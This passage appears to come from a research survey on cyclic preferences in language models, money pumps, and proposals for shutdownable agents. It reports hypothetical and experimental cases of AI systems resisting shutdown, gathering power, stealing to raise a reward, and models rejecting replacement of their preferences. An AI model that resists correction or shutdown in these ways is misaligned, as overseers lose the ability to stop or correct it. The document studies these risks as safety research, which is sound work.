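| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In 19 of the 28 cases, the number of rankings is clearly above 1. To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, and its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and city populations it gained little or nothing, even though it had found more than one ranking in most of those cases, so some of those rankings may not be real. In simulations,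 the method became less reliable when there were five true rankings, which casts some doubt on the highest numbers in the table.

Gemma 4 31B fell significantly short of strong transitivity on the moral dilemmas, but the best mixture for its choices on them contains only one ranking. So failing the strong test doesn't necessarily mean a model switches between rankings.

The rankings don't always reflect values, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This is confusion about a fact, so a cycle in such answers isn't evidence of what the model prefers.

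Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with models that have a single ranking, so their results can't rule out a true cycle. A model that draws a ranking at random will sometimes refuse a trader's next swap, while a model with a stable cycle will accept it every time, unless it looks ahead or remembers what it gave up.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

Mixtures did much worse in the study by Wasson and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles. The wrongs came in six groups of seven, ordered by seriousness, and the models saw every pair within a group in both orders. Each combination of model, group and order gives a set of 21 choice rates, one for each pair, so there were 60 sets in all. Wasson and colleagues read these rates directly from the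 models' probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", so they didn't have to estimate them from repeated answers.

| What the 21 choice rates had to fit | Sets that did | GPT-5.2's sets |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50 percent of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 percent of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

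The first row means that 24 sets, or 40 percent, contained at least one cycle. This figure is not directly comparable to the rate of less than 1 percent in *Utility Engineering*, which is a share of triples rather than sets. Seven wrongs make 35 triples, and a single cyclic triple is enough for a set to fail. If cycles occurred independently, 40 percent of sets would fail when only about 1.5 percent of triples were cyclic. Cycles tend to cluster, so the true rate may well be higher. Still, a model that answered at random would almost never have passed, because only about one in 400 of the possible patterns of choice among seven items is transitive.

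As with people, failing the mixture test isn't evidence of a cycle. At least 23 sets fitted one ranking but no mixture.

In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of presentation changed either the ranking or where transitivity failed. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of these problems disappeared. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But Gemini, one of the four, had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets. Averaging can hide such failures, though it can't create them, because the average of several mixtures is also a mixture.

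Wasson and colleagues call the result an artefact, which is fair where the average combines different wrongs. Averaging over the two orders is easier to defend because it cancels a model's bias towards the first or second option, which is why the other studies used both orders. Because Wasson and colleagues averaged over wrongs and orders together, their result doesn't show how many of the failures came from position alone.

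The two studies disagree about mixtures partly because they asked different questions. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts a model's answers better than one noisy ranking does, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether the choice rates fit a mixture exactly. A mixture can be a useful approximation and still fail the exact test. Chawla and colleagues also pooled answers over wordings and orders before fitting their mixtures, and pooling can make a mixture fit.

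Reasoning may be another cause. Wasson and colleagues switched it off because they needed the probabilities of the first token, whereas several of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering. A model that reasons might start from different values on different occasions and choose accordingly, so its answers would look like draws from several rankings. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B doesn't reason first and still seemed to have several rankings on all four tasks.

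It is also unclear whether reasoning makes cycles rarer. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes earlier research in which models followed the axioms of rational choice much more closely when they reasoned for longer. Wasson and colleagues regard the effect of reasoning on moral choices as an open question.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and cycles seem to be more common in these judgments. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to the same question. They asked each model three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7 percent of the triples they tested, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3 percent. They left out triples in which one answer had already beaten both others. Such triples can't form a cycle,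 so the rates over all triples would be lower.

These cycles may be mistakes rather than preferences. The judges were trying to predict which answer people would prefer, and were right only 68 or 69 percent of the time. Long answers also differ in many ways, such as completeness, clarity and accuracy, so a judge can end up with a cycle in the same way as the car buyer.

Even so, cyclic verdicts let whoever arranges a knockout contest between the answers pick the winner, just as the department head could with Mr. S. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work on a related problem, which arises when developers rank models by comparing each one with the same baseline model. If the judge's verdicts are intransitive, the ranking depends on which baseline they choose.

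### Has anyone pumped a language model?

Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper studied money pumps against language models in 2025. According to Andrews, they found that models with intransitive preferences could be directly exploited through a series of trades that extracts value from them.

This makes the danger more than theoretical, but a model's losses to a money pump don't always show that it is exploitable in the strict sense. The standard pump works on myopic agents, and a model that gets each offer in a fresh session has to judge that offer in isolation, without knowing the whole series in advance.

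Most of the cycles in this section also come from choices made in separate sessions. In a real negotiation, the earlier offers usually stay in the prompt. After a model has swapped A for C and C for B, the prompt still shows that it once held A, and the model may refuse to trade B for A−. Its preferences may also change once all three options appear in the same conversation. To test whether a cycle makes a model exploitable, a researcher has to offer the trades in one session.

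A model's stated preferences may not govern what it does, either. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models, which didn't see the promises, judged the pieces and preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to improve their work, since pieces written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons.

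A swap is more like the original two-way choice than an essay is, so this result doesn't show that a pump would fail. Mazeika and colleagues also found that when they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The fitted utilities still leave many choices unexplained, and an exploiter would need to predict every choice in the series.

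*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues on theoretical grounds that any system that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences, and so must be open to a money pump. Even if the argument is sound and a cycle exists somewhere, a trader might not be able to find it, and the options in it might not be worth much. For example, Buchanan and Foster found no cycles among the portfolios they tested on four of their models.

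### Losing money in other ways

Position bias can make a model lose money repeatedly even if it has no cyclic preferences. When Buchanan and Foster offered models a choice between two identical portfolios, several almost always answered with the same letter. This costs nothing when the portfolios are identical, but a trader could exploit it when they differ slightly.

A trader can exploit a model that is sensitive to the order of its options, even if the model has no cyclic preferences among them. Suppose the model holds portfolio A, is nearly indifferent between A and B, and takes whichever is listed first. The trader offers a choice with B listed before A, and the model switches to B. The trader then lists A minus a dollar before B, and the model switches back. It has lost a dollar, and the trader can repeat the process. The model's developer could prevent this by having it answer each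 question in both orders and switch only if the two answers agree.

Inconsistent beliefs can also lose an agent money. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* reports that ChatGPT, when it had to bet on short sentences with the same meaning, didn't recognise that they were equivalent and so accepted bets that were certain to lose money overall. Decision theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It exploits the odds that an agent gives to events, and works even on an agent whose only preference is for more money.

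An AI agent can also lose money because customers outbargain or deceive it. If it runs a shop and gives a discount to every customer with a sad story, it will lose money, perhaps every day. To attribute the loss to cyclic preferences, one would have to find three or more outcomes that the agent ranks in a circle and show that it would have kept the money if it had ranked them consistently.

Markets where traders compete only for money can't show whether language models have cyclic preferences, because a trader who cares only about final earnings can rank every outcome by the amount earned. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had language models buy and sell a risky asset whose fundamental value they knew. Human traders in such experiments often produce bubbles and crashes, but the models mostly traded at prices close to the fundamental value. This suggests that the models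 can avoid one common way of losing money.

A stricter test of exploitability would start with three options that a model ranks in a cycle, whichever option in a pair comes first and over many repetitions. The researcher would check that the cycle remains when each swap carries a small fee, then describe the whole series of offers to the model in advance and carry it out in one session. Running several different money pumps would also help show whether the model is myopic or far-sighted, because the two kinds of agent don't pay in the same pumps. A model that never pays may be following a plan or using its record of past offers, or its cycle may have disappeared when it saw all the options together.

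None of the studies in this section tests the strongest models of late 2026 in this way, or measures how often those models' choices form cycles. The newest models covered include GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Qwen 3.6. The clearest results on GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet come from answers given without reasoning, which is not how people would normally use a model for a long series of trades.

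## Would training, competition or self-modification remove cycles from advanced agents?

Some language models still choose in cycles now and then. Those cycles may not last, if whatever makes an agent more capable also makes its preferences consistent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that this would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, developed the idea in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Their argument has three premises:

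1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will sometimes lose resources and gain nothing it values in return.
2. Competitors will take advantage of such losses, and developers or the agent itself will try to prevent them.
3. More capable agents have been under more of this pressure, or are better at changing themselves.

The conclusion is that advanced agents will act as expected utility maximisers.

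Omohundro argues that self-modification matters most, because competition between businesses or species puts pressure only on weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting. He thinks an AI system that can rewrite itself would look for and remove every weakness it might have, provided this is "not too expensive in terms of resources".

The Arbital article argues that noticing wasted money is enough to make an agent or its programmers fix a preference cycle, even if the agent doesn't care about rationality. In its example, an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and pays $50 for each taxi ride. After three rides it is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. The article concludes that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced agent, because the agent could fix any inconsistency that people can foresee. It allows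 for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that do no harm, or a powerful system that its developers prevent from modifying itself.

Even if all three premises are true, the pressure they describe is pressure to avoid losses, which an agent can do without giving up cyclic preferences. It can stop wasting money on taxis by sticking to a plan, or by refusing to buy back what it gave up. Training that penalised the $150 loss could produce either habit without changing the three preferences. Training can also encourage cycles, as when developers reward a model for matching the majority's choices between pairs of answers and those choices form a cycle.

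### Why an advanced agent might stay exploitable

Bales rejects the premise that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable. An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing until someone exploits the cycle, and few people may be able to. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, only someone who has the mineral can exploit it.

Software may be easier to exploit than people, though. Bales notes that an adversary might get hold of an AI system's source code. A company may also run many copies of one model, so a trader who finds a cycle in one copy can use it against the others.

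Removing the cycle wouldn't stop others from exploiting the agent in the ways that fraudsters lie to their victims, well-informed investors profit from badly informed ones, and powerful countries threaten weak ones. Bales suggests that developers might help an agent more by improving its grasp of finance than by removing cycles from its preferences. This is a good argument about priorities, but it gives less reason to expect cycles to last, since he acknowledges that developers with enough resources could do both.

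Consistency also takes computation. If an agent describes outcomes by 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible outcomes and more than 500 quadrillion pairs. Bales cites work arguing that maximising expected utility is intractable with descriptions this detailed, though an agent could use less detailed ones or approximate. The objection is weaker against transitivity alone. An agent that scores each option as it comes up, using even a very simple fixed formula, will never choose in a cycle, though it is difficult to find a formula whose rankings the agent would accept.

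Bales also points to company boards. They face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Either the cycles do little damage or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the damage. As Bales acknowledges, this evidence is only suggestive. A board whose rivals also vote by majority has no consistent competitor to lose to, and a board that rarely reopens settled questions is already partly protected against cycling.

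He settles on the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards consistency, most strongly in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them. An agent that trades all day might have consistent preferences about prices but cyclic ones about things nobody has ever offered it.

### What a consistent successor costs

Self-modification has a further drawback, which Bales illustrates with an AI system that trains its own successor. The system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor has to lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which the original system considers a worse outcome.

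This assumes that the original system cares which outcomes occur, regardless of who causes them. If it cared only about what it received itself, its successor's choices wouldn't matter to it in this way.

Suppose the original system would pay up to $1 to have A instead of B, $2 to have B instead of C, and $3 to have C instead of A. To remove the cycle, it could drop any one of these preferences and let the other two determine its successor's ranking.

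| Preference dropped | Successor's ranking | Original's loss when the successor chooses between that pair for free | Most the successor would pay to make that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | $1 | $5 |
| B over C | C, A, B | $2 | $4 |
| C over A | A, B, C | $3 | $3 |

In the first row, the successor values B at $2 more than C and C at $3 more than A, so it would pay up to $5 to swap A for B. The original would have paid $1 to avoid that swap, so by its standards the successor could lose up to $6. The last two columns add up to $6 in every row, which is also the most an exploiter could collect by leading the original once around its cycle. The system can't avoid this discrepancy by giving the successor different values, because the original's three preferences add up to $6 around the cycle, while the differences on any single scale add up to zero. But the system can choose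 where the discrepancy falls, and it does best to put it on a pair that the successor will rarely have to choose between.

Whether the repair is worth it depends on how often the successor will face that choice and how much an exploiter could take. Suppose the system drops its preference for A over B, and the successor will choose between A and B 20 times at no charge. The repair then costs $20. Without it, an exploiter could collect almost $6 a round until someone noticed. If p is the probability of meeting such an exploiter and k is the number of rounds, the repair is worth it when:

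p × $6 × k > $20

If the exploiter gets 50 rounds, the possible loss is $300, and the repair is worth it if the chance of meeting an exploiter is above about 7 percent. With five rounds, the chance has to be above 67 percent. If the system would notice the exploitation after one round, the repair is never worth it.

A cheaper option is for the system to keep all three preferences, remember what it has given up, and refuse to take back any option on worse terms. An exploiter could still sell it C for $3 and then B for $2, but the system would refuse to pay another dollar for A. As long as its memory lasted, it would lose at most about $6, however long the exploiter kept trying. In this example, a system with such a memory would have a reason to pay $20 for consistency only if it expected very few choices between A and B, or if keeping the record was expensive.

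All this assumes the system can add up its gains and losses in dollars. If it decided about the repair the same way it decides about A, B and C, its preferences among the possible repairs might be cyclic too.

### Losses without an exploiter

An agent with cyclic preferences can also lose resources when nobody is exploiting it. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving between them.

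Looking ahead doesn't always help. Suppose the agent in Berkeley can take one taxi a day for three days, and each ride costs $50. The only taxi from each city goes to the city the agent likes better, and the agent cares only about where it ends up and how much it spends. A taxi the agent turns down is there again the next day, so this is the repeated-offer pump without an exploiter. The agent foresees that it will ride on both later days, so skipping the first ride would leave it in San Jose. It prefers to end up back in Berkeley, even for another $50, so it takes all three rides and loses $150.

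Ordinary prices limit these losses. An exploiter can charge a different price for each swap, but a taxi company or shop usually doesn't set prices to match one customer's cycle. Suppose every swap costs the same, and the agent with preferences worth $1, $2 and $3 judges each swap by itself. At $1.50 a swap, it trades A for C and C for B, then stops because swapping B for A isn't worth $1.50 to it. It keeps cycling only if the price is below $1, so it loses less than $3 a round, about half of what an exploiter could take.

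Bales adds that losses from ordinary events give an agent a reason to fix only the cycles those events are likely to trigger. Only the possibility of an adversary, who could look for any cycle, would justify fixing them all.

An agent might instead stop trading. If it always stays in Berkeley, it no longer wastes money on taxis, and its developers have no loss to correct, though its preferences remain cyclic. But it also misses good trades. It would turn down a free ride to San Francisco even if someone paid it $20 to go. Competition would favour an agent that refused only the swaps that took it back to where it had been with less money. Competition would also favour an agent with a consistent ranking over one that refused every trade, and the two favoured agents could do equally well.

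### Asking models to repair themselves

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 whether they wanted to change their preferences to remove cycles. The preferences were about cards in Dominion, a game in which players win by adding useful cards to their decks. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked each model which card of each pair it would rather have at a given point in the game. After finding the cycles in the answers, they asked each model about them using three wordings, each with one version about keeping the cycle and one about removing it.

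GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove them every time under all six prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep them. GPT-4 chose removal whether the prompt asked about keeping or removing the cycles, so it wasn't simply answering yes.

The result fits Omohundro's prediction, but the test was easy. A player wants cards in order to win, so a cycle among cards is probably a mistake about what helps, and the player loses nothing it cares about by correcting it. The system in Bales's example would have to give up something it valued for its own sake. GPT-4 also only had to say what it would do, and its answer had no consequences.

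Later experiments suggest that a model's willingness to change depends partly on how developers train it to describe itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements that identified the model with its preferences. The statements contained no wishes or value judgements. The researchers then described a plan to replace the model's preferences with different ones that would do the job equally well. On average, the trained models rejected the plan 24 percentage points more often than the originals did. Models that identified with something that could exist in several copies, such as their preferences or goals, also tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves. A model like this with cyclic preferences might pass them on to its successor. But replacing a whole set of preferences is a much bigger change than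 dropping one, and these choices were also about imagined situations.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Across 54 runs, two Claude models always eventually decided that they were finished. GPT-4o did so in only 11 percent of its runs, and one run that Stroganov extended went through 101 versions. The choice of model generally mattered more than whether it had been told to become better, to become happier or to do as it liked. Values such as honesty and curiosity kept reappearing in the prompts.

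Self-editing doesn't always improve performance either. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different written values, such as openness or conservation, and worked on programming problems. When the agents could edit their values, the spread in their scores shrank to about a third of its size. Agents that started with conservation, a low-scoring value, did better, but those that started with openness, a high-scoring one, did worse. Neither experiment tested for cycles, but both count against the assumption that an agent able to modify itself will reliably find and keep the changes that serve it best.

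### Do more capable models choose more consistently?

If greater capability pushes models towards consistency, stronger models should have fewer cyclic preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in stated preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026). Each model made 900 choices between questions to answer and 720 between professional tasks in fields such as finance and real estate.

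On the questions, cycles became rarer as models scored higher on a general index of ability, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this came from weaker models that tended to favor options in a particular position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, excluding the biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

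The filtered figures are better evidence of whether capability removes cyclic preferences, because a developer can correct for position bias without changing what the model prefers. They are also much less clear. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a model that chooses in a cycle is inconsistent whatever the reason.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found no steady improvement in consistency as models became more capable. They wrote seven versions of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. If a model picks version 4 over some outcome X, picks X over version 5, and prefers version 5 to version 4, its preferences form a cycle. The table gives the share of comparisons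 in which the choice rate never fell as the versions became more attractive.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5, and it helped the GPT-5.4 models most.

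Some of these failures are not cycles. A model fails if it picks version 4 over X in 95 percent of trials and version 5 over X in 90 percent, even though it clearly prefers both to X. The test is so strict that a model could have very few cycles and still do badly on it. Both studies can therefore be right, because stronger models may have fewer cycles among unrelated options without getting better at tracking small differences.

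Consistency also varied by subject. Averaged over the models that reasoned, the pass rate was 89 percent for outcomes about life and species but 39 percent for outcomes about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, more training on the same kind of text might not remove the inconsistency. The researchers propose using their test as a training signal, which would target the inconsistency directly.

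Bales raises the possibility that greater intelligence makes consistency harder, because an agent that notices more differences between options has more ways to contradict itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer some related evidence in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models many times on the same problems and measured how much of the error came from inconsistent answers rather than the same mistake repeated. The inconsistent share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, it fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, even though larger models made fewer errors overall.

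Inconsistent errors of this kind are noise, not cyclic preferences. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging would not remove a stable cycle, because the agent would make the same three choices every time.

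## Would having no highest value keep an agent from pursuing a single goal?

A preference cycle that survived training might even have an advantage. Many people fear that an advanced AI with one overriding goal, such as making paperclips, would use everything within reach to pursue it and stop anyone from switching the system off. An agent with no highest value seems to have nothing to maximise at the expense of everything else. McCulloch wrote that an organism with his six-neuron net was "too rich to submit to a summum bonum", but he didn't discuss power or safety.

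An agent whose preferences form a cycle has no highest value, but it might still push the world towards an extreme, and it might still gather power or resist being shut down.

### Three extremes in a circle

Suppose an AI system manages an inhabited island. It can cover the island with solar panels (A), wheat (B) or data centres (C), and it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It has no favourite, but the residents lose their homes in all three cases. The options in a preference cycle can be arbitrarily extreme. Adding a harmless option to the cycle, such as leaving the island alone, doesn't help much, because the system would prefer one of the other options to it.

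The system also needs land, machines and money whichever option it is working towards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a related result, that a reward-maximising agent does better by staying on under most possible reward functions, because it can't reach any other state once it shuts down. The result covers agents that give each state a number, so it doesn't directly cover cyclic preferences, but the same reasoning applies. If the system prefers each of A, B and C to being switched off, it has a reason to stay on whichever of them it is pursuing. The uncovered-choice rule and the maximal lottery would both exclude being switched off.

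A designer could try including shutdown in the cycle. Suppose the system prefers covering the island with solar panels to planting wheat, planting wheat to being switched off, and being switched off to covering the island with solar panels. Once it had covered the island with panels, it would let people switch it off. If it had planted wheat instead, it would pay to stay on.

The best argument for cyclic preferences as a safeguard is that they waste an agent's resources. A system that judged each swap separately would keep clearing the island and rebuilding, and an exploiter could charge it every time, leaving it with less for anything else. But it would also never finish building, whereas a system that liked solar panels best could stop once it had covered the island. The exploiter would gain whatever it took from the system, and might have a single goal of its own. And if the system learned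 to stick to a plan, it would no longer waste resources this way.

Other people could also decide which extreme the system ends up with. Someone who controls the order of its options can steer it, as the department head steered Mr. S. If its developers repair the cycle, its new favourite depends on which preference they drop. These points rest on argument, not on experiments with cyclic agents.

### Leaving moral questions open

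Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gave a different reason for AI systems to do without a single scale of value. He started from cycles among moral judgements, which he saw as a problem to solve. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had shown that some plausible principles about populations conflict. One of his theorems applies to four possible worlds (the numbers here are only illustrations):

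1. A million people have very good lives, with a welfare of 100 each.
2. The same million have a welfare of 101, and a far larger number of extra people have lives barely worth living, with a welfare of 1.
3. As many people as in world 2 all have a welfare of 2.
4. The same number of people all have a welfare of 3.

World 2 seems at least as good as world 1, since the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2, because everyone in it is equally well off and most people gain. World 4 is better than world 3 for everyone. But many people think a world of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so they rank world 1 at least as high as world 4, which makes the ranking cyclic.

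Eckersley proposed that an AI system should leave some of these comparisons open, and proved that it must leave at least two open. If only the comparison between worlds 1 and 4 were open, the other three judgements would settle that comparison by transitivity. The system could instead give each judgement a probability of being wrong. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25 percent or more. For a cycle of n judgements, at least one probability is 1/n or more.

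These theorems show how much uncertainty a consistent agent needs, but they don't show that uncertainty makes it safe. Eckersley offered two unproven conjectures about safety. The first is that powerful agents with open-ended objectives held with certainty will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He supported them by comparison with totalitarian movements, which have often claimed moral certainty.

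An uncertain agent can still want power. If it can't tell whether A or B is better, money and control will help it bring about whichever it settles on. The risk depends largely on what the agent does while it is undecided. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking people and choosing at random, but an agent that chooses at random between two drastic actions still takes a drastic action. His second conjecture is most plausible for an agent that expects to learn from people what it should do, because it couldn't learn from them if it disabled them.

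### Uncertainty about what people want

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied an agent of that kind in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their game, a robot wants only what a human wants, but has to learn what that is from the human's choices. It can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let the human decide whether to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

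Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 3 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −2, while doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 1 on average. If the human always decides correctly, asking is worth 1.8, because the human will stop the plan whenever it is bad. If the human decides wrongly 20 percent of the time, asking is worth 1.28. But with the same human, a robot that treated the plan as certain to be worth 1 would value asking at 0.8, so it would go ahead without asking.

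Benavoli and colleagues proved that the robot always defers to a perfectly rational human. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it takes its uncertainty into account. Even then, it may act without asking. In the example, if the human were wrong 40 percent of the time, asking would be worth 0.76, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

The incomplete preferences in the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper belong to the human. Someone who can't compare two options may choose differently the next time she has to pick between them. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat the change as a mistake, which gives it less reason to ask her. The paper concludes that the robot has to allow for gaps in her preferences.

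Benavoli and colleagues solve the shutdown problem by giving the robot a highest value. Once the human has told it to shut down, obeying takes priority over any amount of success at its task. (A "non-Archimedean" utility lets some values count infinitely more than others.) This is close to the opposite of a heterarchy. The proof concerns what the robot should value, and they acknowledge that a robot would find this priority hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

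### An agent that won't pay to stay on

The most developed proposal based on preferential gaps limits them to choices between running for different lengths of time. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent can prefer making five paperclips in a day to making four, but it has no preference between running for one day and running for two, however many paperclips it would make.

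The agent needs preference gaps here rather than indifference, because indifference is transitive. If it were indifferent between making one paperclip in a day and some two-day run, and also between that run and making none in a day, it would be indifferent between making one paperclip in a day and making none.

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between running times need not resist shutdown half the time, because real actions only change how likely each running time is. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of resources to make an early shutdown less likely.

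| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each running time, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, and allows it. He compares the agent to a customer at a shop that gives away ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

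He proves that the agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good as resisting for every running time and better for at least one. Resisting nearly always takes time or energy that the agent could have used for its goal, so he expects this condition to hold in almost all situations.

The agent is still a maximiser. When it compares two options that could each lead to the same running times, it adds up each option's value for every running time and ignores how likely each running time is. Its preferences over such options are complete, and Thornley expects competent agents to face only choices of this kind. The agent in his example has the single goal that people fear. It would turn the island into a paperclip factory if nobody stopped it, and the gaps in its preferences are meant to let people stop it.

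Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make the agent reckless. Suppose it wants to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally, with a 99 percent chance of staying on and making another $100, or steal $2, with a 99 percent chance of being shut down before it can make the other $100. Working brings in $100 on average, and stealing brings in $3. But stealing brings in $1 more than working if the agent is shut down early, and also $1 more if it stays on. Because the agent ignores how likely each case is, it steals. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and train it to care about the law.

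Another exception arises if the agent would take successfully resisting shutdown as a sign of its own power. It might then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resisted and kept running, so allowing shutdown would no longer be better in both columns. Thornley answers that succeeding with little effort would be an even stronger sign of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this small effort raises its chance of staying on from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

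Agents of this kind may be exploitable too, because they violate independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley acknowledges that the threat of money pumps might lead them to change their preferences and start resisting shutdown, but he expects this change to be difficult and to take substantial resources. He also argues that an agent that won't spend resources to avoid shutdown won't spend them to hide the change, so people could notice it and intervene.

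### Training models not to care how long they run

Unlike the arguments about cycles and moral uncertainty, Thornley's proposal has some experimental support. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports the first tests, on simple agents that moved around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended them to neural networks and new grids. The agents collected coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent faced the same grid 32 times in a row, and the reward for a coin was:

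0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose an agent with two possible lengths has chosen the long run eight times and the short run twice. On its next run, the formula multiplies the reward for a long run by 0.73 and the reward for a short run by 1.37. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in every run.

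On grids they hadn't seen before, the trained agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. An agent that chose one length 79 percent of the time would get the same score. The trained agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had than agents with an ordinary reward did, by 11 percent with one training method and 18 percent with another.

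The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds tests of two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 questions about choosing between short and long runs with known results, then tested them on a different kind of question, where the model could accept a lower score for each running time in return for a better chance of a long run. Accepting this trade always raised the average score, as it did in Thornley's paperclip example.

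| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training never included questions about paying to change the odds, so the models carried over something from one kind of choice to another. But they still gave paying a probability of more than 20 percent, whereas an agent of the kind Thornley describes would never pay. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every running time, so part of what it learned may have been to avoid the subject. Both models only answered questions about imaginary tasks.

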